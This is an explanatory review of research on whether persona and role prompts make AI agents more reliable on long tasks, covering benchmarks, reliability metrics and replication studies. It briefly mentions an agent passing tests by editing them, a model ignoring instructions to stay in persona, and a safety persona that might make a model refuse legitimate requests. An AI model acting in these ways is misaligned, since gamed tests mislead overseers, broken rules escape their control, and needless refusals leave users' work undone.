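# Do persona and role prompts change how reliably AI agents complete long tasks?

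## What is a persona prompt, and what counts as reliability on a long task?

A persona prompt is text that assigns a language model a profession, character, personality or social identity. Developers often put one at the top of an agent's instructions, such as "You are a senior software engineer", because they expect it to improve the model's work. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it stops. Its tasks can take dozens or even hundreds of actions, often with nobody watching, so developers care more about how often it completes a task correctly than about an occasional excellent run.

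Below is an invented prompt for a coding agent, with its parts marked.

| Text in the prompt | Part |
|---|---|
| You are a senior software engineer. | Role sentence |
| Fix the bug described in issue.txt. The work is done when every test in the tests folder passes. | Task specification |
| Read a file before you edit it. Never edit the tests. Ask before deleting anything. | Tool rules |
| End with a summary of at most five lines that names each file you changed. | Output format |

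A role sentence is a one-sentence persona prompt that adds no instructions. If a developer deletes it from a bug-fixing agent's prompt, the agent still has the task specification, which covers what to fix and what counts as done, and the rules for how to work. If the developer instead expands it into a page about how a senior engineer works, that page is a profile. It might tell the agent to reproduce the bug before changing the code, rerun the tests after each edit, and keep the change small. Most of that advice would be useful to an agent with no role.

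Model developers separate these parts in their prompt templates, but task requirements can still end up in the identity section. OpenAI recommends sections headed Identity, Instructions, Examples and Context, and Google's Gemini guide has separate tags for role, instructions, constraints and output format. Yet in OpenAI's sample prompt for a coding assistant, the Identity section mentions that the code must run in Internet Explorer 6, and no other section names that browser. Removing the Identity section to test its effect would therefore also remove part of the task specification.

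### Kinds of persona

A professional role names an occupation and implies competence in it. A character has a name and a manner to maintain. In one Anthropic example, the model becomes "AcmeBot", the assistant of a fictional company, with a list of duties. Personality traits describe a temperament, such as "precise, analytical, and persistent" in Google's template for Gemini 3. Social identities give the model an age, a gender, a nationality or a religion. Bare identity statements, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a line with the model's name, imply no particular skill. In experiments, the baseline is the same model and task with either no persona or, often, only a bare identity statement.

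There is no good reason to expect all of these to have the same effect. The word "persistent" bears directly on what an agent does after a failed tool call, while a nationality has no obvious bearing on fixing a software bug. A professional role might affect which checks the model carries out, or only its vocabulary. Real prompts also combine these kinds of description. Google's template includes the model's name, a specialist field and three traits in two sentences, and testing those sentences together could not show which element caused any change in the results.

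A persona can also belong to someone other than the agent. People who test customer-service agents sometimes have a second model play the customer, with a persona prompt such as an impatient traveller who has lost a booking number. That prompt makes the agent's task harder or easier without changing the agent's own role, so studies of simulated users address a different question from studies of agents' roles. It is easy to confuse the user's persona with the agent's. For example, Google advises people who use Gemini in Google Cloud to include their own level of expertise in a request, but its sample sentence, "You are an expert software developer using Google Cloud", appears to describe the model.

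### How an agent runs

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard agent loop. The agent receives an instruction and observes its environment, which may be a web page, a folder of files or a database. It plans, selects an action using its memory, carries the action out and updates its record of the current state, then observes the environment again.

Much of this happens outside the model, in the harness, which is the software that supplies the tools, passes the messages and enforces the limits. In the bug-fixing example, the harness sends the prompt to the model, and the model replies with a request to open issue.txt. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the transcript and sends the transcript back. This repeats until the model answers without asking for a tool, or until the run reaches its budget, a cap on calls, time or tokens (the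 word fragments that models process).

The harness normally sends the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages, with every call. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so anything missing from the current input can't influence the output. For example, the "instructions" setting in OpenAI's programming interface applies to a single request. Even a developer who has OpenAI store the conversation must supply the instructions again at the next turn, or the model continues without them. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* similarly describes the model as processing the system instructions, which may include a role, every time it receives a prompt.

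So a run of 50 calls sends the model the role sentence 50 times, and it could in principle influence every one of those decisions, for better or worse. A 10-token role sentence adds only 500 tokens over the run, but a 1,000-token profile adds 50,000. Caching makes repeated text cheaper, and OpenAI advises developers to keep reusable content at the start of the prompt for that reason, but the profile still takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

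### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advise

All three companies recommend roles somewhere in their documentation. They promise rather different things.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the current Claude models, says that a role in the system prompt "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and that a single sentence is enough to make a difference. Its sample sentence describes a helpful coding assistant that specializes in Python. Anthropic made much stronger claims in an earlier version of the advice, which called role prompting the most powerful way to use a system prompt and listed "Enhanced accuracy" first among the benefits, before tone and focus.

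The support for that older claim was a set of paired sample answers. In one pair, the model reviews a software licence and finds it standard when given no role, but urges the reader not to sign when cast as general counsel of a large technology company. However, the prompt with the role also says that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion. In a second pair, on quarterly finances, the prompt with the role adds that investors want aggressive growth and worry about how fast the company is spending. In both pairs, the added text could account for the sharper answer. The tests behind Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* found that expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy on single questions.

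OpenAI's advice on roles is strongest for coding agents. It tells developers to frame GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, as a software engineering agent "with well-defined responsibilities", and to combine this with examples of tool use, thorough testing and formatting standards. OpenAI calls the combination effective, but it promises better reliability only from the examples of tool calls. OpenAI's *Prompting* treats role and tone as general guidance for the system message and puts task details in the user's messages.

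The sample prompts in *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to its current model family, cover when to continue without asking, how much to test and when to delegate work to other agents. None gives the model a profession or a character. The guide also warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to context files, which are files of standing project instructions, such as AGENTS.md, that a coding agent loads. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files, so the warning matters for anyone who keeps a persona profile in one.

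Google's advice varies with the audience. *Prompting best practices*, written for general users, defines a persona as "The expertise you want AI to draw from", which seems to imply that a persona affects the substance of the answer. Google tells developers that a persona is optional, while the objective and instructions are essential, and that a persona can influence style and tone. The Gemini developer guide recommends placing a role definition in the system instructions or at the start of the user's prompt.

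The same guide contains the only claim from the three companies that links a prompt with a role sentence to results on agent benchmarks. Its system prompt template opens "You are a very strong reasoner and planner" and continues with nine numbered groups of rules on matters such as the order of operations, the risk of each action and when to retry a failed call. Google says that researchers evaluated the template and that it improves performance on benchmarks where an agent must follow a complicated rulebook while dealing with a user. Google gives no separate result for the opening sentence, and the rules seem more likely to have caused the improvement. The opening also seems to conflict with Google's advice, in a checklist for faulty prompts, to remove flattery because it no longer helps models and often makes them perform worse.

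Google warns that Gemini 3 takes an assigned persona seriously and "will sometimes ignore instructions" to stay true to it. If that is right, an agent with a persona might do the task well while breaking other rules in the prompt, and a single success rate would not show this.

### Four measures of reliability

**Mean task success** is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. In the bug-fixing example, a run succeeds if every test passes at the end. Most comparisons of prompts report this figure, often from one run per task.

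**Consistency over repeated runs** matters because language models are not deterministic: the same agent with the same prompt may fix a bug on Monday and fail on Tuesday. The usual way to express consistency is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k runs on a task succeed. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the runs are independent of each other, all k succeed with probability pᵢ^k. Averaging over n tasks gives

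pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + pₙ^k) / n

Suppose two agents both average 60%. Agent A always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, while agent B solves every task 60% of the time. The share of tasks on which all three of three runs succeed (pass^3) is 60% for agent A and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, for agent B. With a mean of 60%, pass^3 cannot fall below agent B's figure or rise above agent A's. Agent A is the better one to leave unattended because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

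The ranking reverses if only one success is needed. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, written as pass@3, stays at 60% for agent A but reaches 93.6% for agent B. This measure suits a developer who can generate several attempts and reliably pick out a good one. That isn't possible when each attempt has immediate effects, such as sending emails or changing a live database.

A persona could move an agent from B's pattern towards A's without changing the mean, and one run per task would not reveal the shift. Raising an observed success rate to the power k is also an unsafe way to estimate pass^k. If two of three runs succeed, the observed rate cubed is about 30%, although the only available set of three runs contains a failure. A better method is to run each task m times, count the c successes, and compute the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes.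 That share is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. Testers then average it over the tasks.

**Instruction adherence** is how closely a run follows the rules in its prompt, whether or not the task gets done. An agent that makes the tests pass by editing them has broken a tool rule, but a checker that uses only the test results will count the run as a success. Testers can score adherence by rule or by run. If an agent follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and the lapses are independent, it scores 95% by rule but follows all ten in only about 60% of runs.

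**Finishing within budget** is the share of runs that reach a correct result before the cap on tokens, calls or time. This can conflict with the other measures. According to Google, making an agent more persistent raises its success rate but risks higher token costs and endless loops, so the word "persistent" in a persona might help on one measure and hurt on another. Profiles that demand extra checking carry a similar risk. Anthropic advises developers to delete instructions to verify work when they move to Claude Opus 5, which checks its own work well without them, because they can cause needless checking that uses extra time and tokens.

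### Why a small effect might matter over many steps

Wang and colleagues measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need to complete it. They count eight actions for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. Under this definition, a simple step does not count as a long task just because an agent takes 50 actions failing at it.

On a long task, small error rates compound quickly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If a persona raised the rate per step by half a percentage point, to 98.5%, the chance would rise by about 11 points, to 47%. If it lowered the rate to 97.5%, the chance would fall to 28%. On this arithmetic, an effect too small to show up in an ordinary test on single questions could decide whether an agent is worth using.

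The arithmetic assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the run. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. For example, agents can recover from mistakes. A coding agent that makes a typing error gets an error message and fixes the line. If an agent catches and repairs half its mistakes, the two success rates become about 61% and 69%, and the persona's advantage shrinks from 11 percentage points to 8.

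One mistake can also lead to others. In one case from Wang and colleagues, a shell command fails for lack of permission, the agent misses the error, and it keeps issuing commands that depend on a change that never happened. In their more extreme example, a robot arm may move a single coloured cube reliably but fail completely when the job takes three moves in sequence. If each move had an independent 98% chance of success, the arm would complete all three about 94% of the time. Clustering can also make an agent more reliable than the formula predicts, because when most of the errors fall in a few runs, more of the other runs are error-free.

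Another assumption, and the most doubtful, is that the role improves every step a little, which it must do for the gain to compound. The harness sends the role sentence with every call, so it could affect every step, but it might affect only the opening plan or the decision to stop. The benefit would then come once per run and would not compound. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude models, now a generation or more old, and found that planning and memory errors came to dominate as tasks grew longer. A role sentence supplies neither a plan nor a memory, though a profile might tell the agent to write its plan down.

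## Do expert roles make single answers more accurate?

Most tests of expert roles use single questions, because these are easy to run by the thousand and can usually be graded against an answer key. The model reads a question, with or without a persona in front of it, and gives one answer. If a role improved the individual decisions in an agent's run, some of that improvement should also appear in these tests. It seemed to in 2023, but later tests, with newer models and more questions, mostly found small effects, some positive and some negative.

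### The gains of 2023

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known gain in accuracy from a role prompt. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) covering arithmetic, common sense and small puzzles. Their role prompt raised accuracy from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options each.

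The researchers first write a message that gives the model a role suited to the task. For arithmetic, the message says that the model is an excellent maths teacher who always teaches problems correctly and that the user is one of the students. They collect several replies and keep the one that seems most in character. In the reply they kept for arithmetic, the model promises clear explanations and ends by inviting the user to explore the wonders of mathematics. The researchers then put the message and the chosen reply before every question in the benchmark, so the model answers as if it had already accepted the role.

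The role prompt scored higher than the plain question on 10 of the 12 benchmarks. On the other two, GPT-3.5 already scored above 97% and the role made almost no difference. The role added 29, 34 and 60 percentage points on three puzzle benchmarks that GPT-3.5 tended to answer without any written working. On the other nine, where it already wrote out its working, the average gain was about 3 points.

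Writing out the steps helps because a language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore use intermediate results it has written down, instead of having to work out the whole answer before its first word. One of the puzzles asks for the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", joined together. Without a role, GPT-3.5 answered "saznln". Told to act as a teacher, it listed each name with its last letter, then joined the letters correctly into "sann". Teachers explain their steps, and Kong and colleagues concluded that the role implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning.

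That explanation fits the puzzle results better than the AQuA results. The usual explicit trigger, "Let's think step by step", scored 53.9% on AQuA, barely above the plain question. Kong and colleagues argue that the role produced better reasoning on AQuA. They tested several versions of the prompt to find out which parts mattered.

| Text before each AQuA question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
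| One sentence making the model a maths teacher, and a request to answer | 57.1% |
| A fuller description of the teacher, with the user as a student | 60.2% |
| A similar description, followed by a reply in character | 61.4% |
| The same, with one more sentence at the end of the reply | 63.8% |

AQuA has only 254 questions, so the short role accounts for nine more correct answers and the whole prompt for 26. The extra sentence in the last row, about the wonders of mathematics, accounts for six. That sentence seems unlikely to help with algebra. The model's answers probably shift a little with any change of wording. If so, some of the other differences in the table may also be due to chance.

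Roles unrelated to mathematics also raised accuracy, so mathematical expertise can't explain their gains. On AQuA, the model scored 59.8% as either a police officer or a farmer, one question behind its score as a mathematician and well above its score with no role. Roles that implied incompetence lowered the score, to 45.3% for a "math rookie" with no talent for the subject.

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) tested expertise more directly in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They gave Vicuna-13B, a small open model, questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and asked which option it would choose "if you were" a given person. For a question on high school computer science, that person might be an expert in that subject, in another science, or in a remote field such as history. On average, the model answered most accurately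 as an expert in the exact subject, less accurately as an expert in the same broad field, and least accurately as an expert in a different field.

Salewski and colleagues took the model's answer from the next token after the question, so the model had no room to write out its working. The ordering of the personas must therefore have some cause other than step-by-step reasoning. However, the experiment compared experts with each other and with four neutral personas, such as "average student", but never with the question alone. If a computer science expert beats a historian on computer science, this design can't show whether the expert role helped or the historian role hurt.

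*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest claim of the three, that proper prompting can "drastically" improve the quality of answers. For each request, GPT-3.5 writes a paragraph about the ideal person to handle it, then answers as that person. GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers, in random order, and preferred the expert's answer in 48.5% of them and the ordinary answer in 23%.

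This test measured preference, and the grader had no answer key. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and a judge may mistake length for quality. The profiles also contain useful material. The profile for a request to describe the structure of an atom mentions protons, neutrons, electrons, the nucleus and the shells around it, which is close to an outline of the answer. A fixed line asking the model to imagine being an expert in the field did not change the average answer length.

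### Larger tests find little

In June 2024, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested expert prompting with answer keys. They picked 150 questions by hand from each of five reasoning benchmarks, because many benchmark questions contain errors, and gave all 750 to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The expert role raised accuracy by about 1% on average, with a p-value of 0.21. In other words, if the role did nothing, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in five. (One sentence in the paper calls the improvement significant, apparently by mistake, since the next one says that the original result did not replicate.)

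GPT-4 may still have been right to prefer the expert answers, since an answer can be richer without being more correct. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate GPT-4o mini's answers to 1,140 open questions on several scales from one to five. Accuracy averaged 4.05 both without a role and with a general expert role. It fell to about 4.0 when software picked a specialist role for each question, even though those answers scored higher for expertise. These ratings come from another model rather than an answer key, so they are weak evidence about accuracy, but they show how a judge can find more depth in answers that are no more accurate.

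Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023) ran the largest search for a helpful persona, and their conclusion changed when they revised the paper. The first version, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, tested 162 roles on three open models with 2,457 MMLU questions. They reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20% over the question alone, and that roles from social life, such as "friend", did especially well. The revised version, whose title includes "Personas in System Prompts Do Not Improve Performances of Large Language Models", again tested 162 personas, but on nine models from four families with 2,410 questions. Most personas made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy.

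The revision changed the models, the questions and the prompt templates together, so we can't be certain which change removed the gain. The change of models seems the most likely cause. The first set included one with only 1.3 billion parameters, and almost any introductory sentence might help such a weak model treat the text as a question that needs an answer. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) still repeats what appears to be the first version's finding in its review of earlier work.

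In the revised paper, a persona from the right field, such as a lawyer for a legal question, did only 0.4 percentage points better than one from the wrong field, such as a doctor.

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a developer could pick a good persona in advance. They divided the questions into a training set, a small validation set and a test set, and tried several ways of choosing:

- One method took whichever persona had done best on the training questions.
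- Another matched the wording of the persona to the wording of the question.
- A third used a small classifier to identify the question's subject, which it did correctly 78% of the time, and then took the best training persona from that field.
- A fourth used a classifier trained to predict directly which personas would lead to a right answer.

Most of these were only marginally better than choosing a persona at random, and for the Qwen model they were worse. But accuracy rose sharply when the researchers used the test answers to pick the best persona for each question. So for many questions some persona led to the right answer, but nobody could tell which one beforehand. The Wharton tests mentioned earlier suggest the same.

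### Three requirements for a persona

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) set out three requirements for how a persona should affect a model. They then tested personas on nine open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in all.

**Expertise advantage** means that an expert in the subject should do at least as well as no persona. The measure is a simple difference:

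advantage = accuracy with the expert persona − accuracy with no persona

This should never be negative. It may be zero, since a good model ought to be competent without anyone telling it to be.

**Robustness** means that irrelevant details should make no difference. The researchers gave the model one of twelve names, or one of six favourite colours, and took the worst result in each group:

robustness = lowest value of (accuracy with an irrelevant persona − accuracy with no persona)

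This should be zero.

**Fidelity** means that relevant details should have the effect they imply, so a graduate should outscore someone with a primary school education. The measure, Kendall's τ, compares the expected order of the personas with the order of their actual scores:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

If three personas should rank A, B, C from lowest to highest, but their scores rank them B, A, C, then two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ is 1/3. It ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement.

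Expert roles either improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Most results therefore met the requirement on expertise, but the requirement is lenient, because a persona with no effect passes it. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result. Expert roles written for each question did not make it significantly worse on any of the 27 tasks, and one type improved it on ten. Very narrow expert roles lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on six tasks and raised it on three.

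A fixed role for a whole task, such as "expert in math", had a positive average effect that was too small to distinguish from zero. Only roles that another model had written for the individual question produced significant gains. For one maths question, the role was an expert in the properties of the ceiling function, which rounds numbers up. Such a role also contains a hint about the kind of problem.

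The models did much worse on robustness. Including names or favourite colours in the prompt significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and mostly lowered it. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

The robustness measure exaggerates the problem somewhat. Even if names had no effect and the 13 prompts differed only by chance, the worst of the twelve names would score below the prompt without a name 12 times in 13. But chance can't produce a drop of almost 30 points on tasks with hundreds of questions. A separate analysis that averaged over the irrelevant personas, instead of taking the worst, also found a significant loss. Part of the loss may come from the scoring. A program searched each response for the answer, and it could miss a correct one if the persona changed how the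 model phrased its last line. In that case the loss in reasoning would be smaller, but the phrasing would still be a problem for anyone whose software has to read the output.

Fidelity was positive on average but weak. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points with each further step in the persona's education, 0.8 with each step in specialization, and 0.2 with each step closer to the right field.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to fix these faults with extra instructions. One told the model that irrelevant attributes must not affect the quality of its answer. Another had the model answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in character. The instructions improved robustness in the two largest models, both with at least 70 billion parameters, but lowered the performance of the smaller ones.

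### Why the results disagree

The two groups of studies tested different models, and by 2024 most models wrote out their working without a prompt. When Vaugrante and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions that year, the average gain across six models was zero. The added sentence lengthened GPT-4o's answers from 531 to 931 characters on average, but its accuracy hardly changed. If roles produced the large gains on Kong and colleagues' puzzles by getting the model to write out its working, that effect would be small in newer models.

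The baseline matters just as much, because a weak baseline can produce a gain as easily as a good persona can. Khan and colleagues tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and reported improvements of up to 44 percentage points. The largest was on AQuA, where Gemma 3 12B went from 23% to 67%. But AQuA questions have five options, so blind guessing would score about 20%, and the same model solved 86% of a set of school arithmetic problems without any role.

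A model that solves most arithmetic problems should do better than guessing on algebra, so the problem is probably in how its answers were scored. The scoring program accepted the first text that matched the answer format, in this case a capital letter from A to E. A solution that began with the word "A" could be scored as option A. On a multiple-choice reading test, the same model's score rose from 24% to 84%. If the role prompt mainly led the model to state its answer in a form the program could read, the gain on that test is real but has little to do with expertise.

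Kong and colleagues' 10-point gain on AQuA is also uncertain because the test has only 254 questions. Each accuracy score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4 if the errors are independent, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 points. Comparing the two prompts question by question would usually narrow that range. When they sampled ten answers per question and took the most common one, the gap shrank to 7 points. Zheng and colleagues' revised study used 2,410 questions, which reduces the standard error of one score to about 1 point and makes a chance difference of 10 points much less likely.

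### Choosing a persona after seeing the results

Suppose a researcher tries many personas on one benchmark and reports the best. Even if no persona has any effect, the best score will be higher than the average, because some prompts get lucky. For m prompts that share the same true accuracy p on n questions, and whose scores vary independently,

expected best score ≈ p + c × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where c is the expected largest value among m draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.27 for 6 prompts and 1.95 for 24. On a benchmark the size of AQuA with a true accuracy of 60%, the best of 6 prompts would score about 64% on average and the best of 24 about 66%.

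Real prompts are tested on the same questions, so their scores are correlated and the inflation is smaller. If the correlation between scores is r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 24 useless prompts would still appear to gain about 4 points.

Khan and colleagues' main results have this problem. They tested two roles on most of their open models, which had themselves selected the roles as suitable, and eight roles on three of the OpenAI models. They tried each role before the question, after it, and split around it. They then reported only the best combination of role and position for each model and benchmark, and compared it with two baselines. The role prompts beat the baseline in about two-thirds of the comparisons.

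A role prompt winning two-thirds of these contests is no evidence that roles help in general. If all six role prompts and both baselines were equally good, a role prompt would come out best 75% of the time. This comparison is rough because the prompts were not truly interchangeable, as the step-by-step wording clearly hurt some models on one of the benchmarks. Khan and colleagues also warn against reading much into single-digit gains on small benchmarks, and they ran no paired significance tests.

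Kong and colleagues' AQuA result has a milder version of the same weakness. The 63.8% is the highest score among the four prompt designs in the table above, all tested on the same 254 questions.

Zheng and colleagues also measured accuracy when the best of 162 personas is picked for each question. With that many attempts, a model that switches between two answers, one of them correct, will nearly always give the correct one at least once. A fair test would compare this gain with the gain from picking the best of 162 rewordings of a neutral prompt for each question.

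Choosing the persona on one set of questions and measuring it on another avoids this problem, and the benefit nearly vanished when Zheng and colleagues did so. The variation may still be useful. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Kim and colleagues improved accuracy on reasoning questions by producing one answer with a persona and one without, then selecting between them. This method needs a good way to tell which answer is right.

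### Newer models and bare identity statements

The 2026 studies disagree about which models benefit from roles. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), which used MMLU and a revised version of it, found that stronger models tended to gain more, while weaker ones often gained little or got worse. Khan and colleagues recommend roles particularly for small models, but the scoring and selection problems above weaken their case. *Cognitive Enhancement* also found that translating the role prompt into another language could change the result significantly.

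Many agents now run on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Khan and colleagues did not include these models. They argue that roles remain useful as a cheap alternative to reasoning models, but this doesn't show whether adding a role to a reasoning model helps. If the earlier gains came from roles prompting models to write out their working, a role would probably add little to a model that always does so.

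In contrast to the other results, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas raised the scores of models trained on a reasoning model's output, though they generally lowered those of ordinary chat models, with losses on knowledge questions. They suggest that the models that improved had learned to start reasoning in response to any long, structured context, so the expert's identity hardly mattered. If so, a long context file might work as well as a profile.

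Bare identity statements have received less attention than professions. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used them as a control, comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and with no persona, on seven models and five sets of questions. The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases for every model and every set, which partly answers the objection that all persona effects are noise. However, more variation doesn't mean higher accuracy, and some of the questions were about beliefs and values, where a persona might be expected to change the answer.

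The first version of Zheng and colleagues' study included roles such as "AI language model". This category performed worst for one model and ranked fifth for another, so developers have no reason to expect such a role to help or hurt much.

### From single answers to long tasks

An agent usually keeps one role for the whole run, while its work changes from step to step. A coding agent may read an error report, search a folder, write a regular expression and decide whether to delete a file, all as a "senior software engineer". In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests, the closest match to this is the fixed expert role, which brought no significant gain. The roles that did help were rewritten for every question. An agent could do something similar by having a model write a new role before each step, but this would add a model call each time and keep changing the system prompt.

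These studies also provide little evidence about consistency. Kong, Vaugrante, Luz de Araujo and their colleagues all set the models to choose the most probable token every time, which removes most of the variation between runs. And a model can't recover from a mistake on a multiple-choice question, because it gets no error message and can't try again.

The average effects are small, but they would add up over a long task if they applied to every step. If a role from a closer field improved every step by 0.2 percentage points, the figure from *Principled Personas*, the agent in the earlier 50-step example would complete about 40% of its tasks instead of 36%. But the 0.2-point gain is an average over exam questions, and the effect varied by subject. Expert roles tended to help or make no difference in history, and to hurt or make no difference in physics and engineering. An agent's steps vary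 at least as much, so a role might help with some and hurt others in the same run.

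## Do personas improve instruction following and judged quality?

Much of an agent's work, such as a bug report or a migration plan, can be good or bad but has no single correct answer, and the user may also want it in a particular length or layout. Researchers mainly evaluate such work by having another language model, the judge, score it, or by writing a program that checks it against explicit rules, such as a word limit. Judges often give persona answers higher scores, but in the most direct test that used a program, models with a persona broke many more rules.

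### Expert personas on MT-Bench

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* covers six open models, five of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 12 personas. Eight were experts in one kind of question, such as maths or coding, and four described a general behaviour, such as monitoring safety. Each had versions of about 150, 75 and 5 tokens. The shortest coding persona is "You are a software engineer." The longest tells the model to handle edge cases, test its code mentally and never write placeholders.

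MT-Bench, the test used for judged quality, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer from 1 to 10. Long personas raised the scores for writing, roleplay, reasoning (+0.40), STEM (+0.60) and extracting facts from a text (+0.65). They lowered the scores for maths (−0.10), humanities (−0.20) and coding (−0.65).

Each category has only ten questions, so these changes are weak evidence. One coding answer dropping from 9 to 2.5 would by itself lower the category average by 0.65. The figures also seem to describe mainly one model, Qwen2.5-7B, because the changes for reasoning, STEM and coding match its separate results exactly. The other models behaved differently.

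| Model | All categories, no persona | All categories, expert persona | Coding, no persona | Coding, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.40 | 6.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 8.30 | 7.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 9.00 | 7.35 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 6.51 | 6.73 | 5.70 | 6.30 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 5.10 | 6.55 |

Mistral did worse with expert personas in all eight categories. Coding scores fell in all three ordinary chat models but rose in the two R1-Distill models. Those two were trained on a reasoning model's output and may benefit from any long context.

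On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. Llama's accuracy fell much further, from 68.4% to 46.3%. It scored 21.8% on social science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The persona for those questions described a helpful assistant, and the same persona lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects by only 6 points, so the social science figure may reflect a fault in the test run.

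Personas had their clearest benefit on safety. A long "safety monitor" persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to trick models into harmful answers, from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals across the 79 prompts used. The five-word version, "You are a safety monitor", gained about half as much. Every prompt in the safety tests was harmful, so the results can't show whether the persona also makes a model refuse legitimate requests, which would leave an agent's tasks unfinished.

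Hu and colleagues also compared personas in the system prompt with personas in the user's message. The position hardly mattered for Qwen or Mixtral, the sixth model. It mattered more for Llama, which responds more strongly to system prompts, and the system prompt seems to have been the better place for Llama's personas. However, the models that responded most strongly to system prompts also lost the most accuracy on MMLU.

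### Why personas might help some tasks and hurt others

Hu and colleagues explain the split by how models learn. In pretraining, a model learns facts by learning to predict text. Developers then use instruction tuning to train it to follow requests, match a tone or format and refuse harmful requests. On Hu and colleagues' account, a persona strengthens the habits from instruction tuning but interferes with knowledge from pretraining, possibly because the extra instructions shift the model away from recalling facts. Consistent with this, longer personas brought larger gains in refusals and judged quality but larger losses on MMLU.

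The account is less convincing for individual categories because it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of results. Hu and colleagues class logical reasoning as a pretraining ability when they explain the lower maths score, but they credit the higher reasoning score to structured formatting, which they class as a product of instruction tuning.

They used the split to build PRISM, a method that decides for each question whether to apply persona behaviour. It works in five steps:

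1. The model writes sample questions for each of the 12 personas.
2. It answers each question twice, once with the matching persona and once without.
3. It compares the two answers, then compares them again in reverse order. The persona wins only if the model picks its answer both times.
4. The researchers train a gate, a small network that reads the model's internal representation of a question and predicts whether a persona would win.
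5. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the winning answers with no persona in the prompt.

For a new question, the gate produces a number between 0 and 1, and the adapter switches on at 0.5 or above. In Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter switched on for about 6% of MMLU questions and roughly three-quarters of the safety prompts. The gate matched the labels from step 3 only 68.8% of the time, compared with 53% for always predicting "no persona".

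Using personas selectively, as PRISM does, still worked better than using them constantly. On a score out of 100 that combines all the tests, Llama scored 67.5 with no persona, 64.6 with expert personas and 70.3 with PRISM. Mistral scored 79.9, 71.4 and 81.5, respectively. PRISM requires access to the model's weights, so developers can't apply it directly to a closed model.

### Deeper answers that are harder to read

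Xiao and colleagues found that the effect of a persona depended on which quality of the answer was being judged. They wrote 38 expert roles, from cardiologist to software architect, for the 1,140 open questions mentioned earlier. In their most elaborate condition, software shortlisted the roles closest to a question, and Gemini Flash picked one. The judge rated each answer on six scales without knowing which condition it came from.

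| Scale (1 to 5) | No role | Specialist role | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.923 | +0.285 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.809 | +0.116 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.780 | +0.031 |
| Time-sensitive correctness | 3.952 | 3.911 | −0.041 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.005 | −0.049 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.550 | −0.346 |

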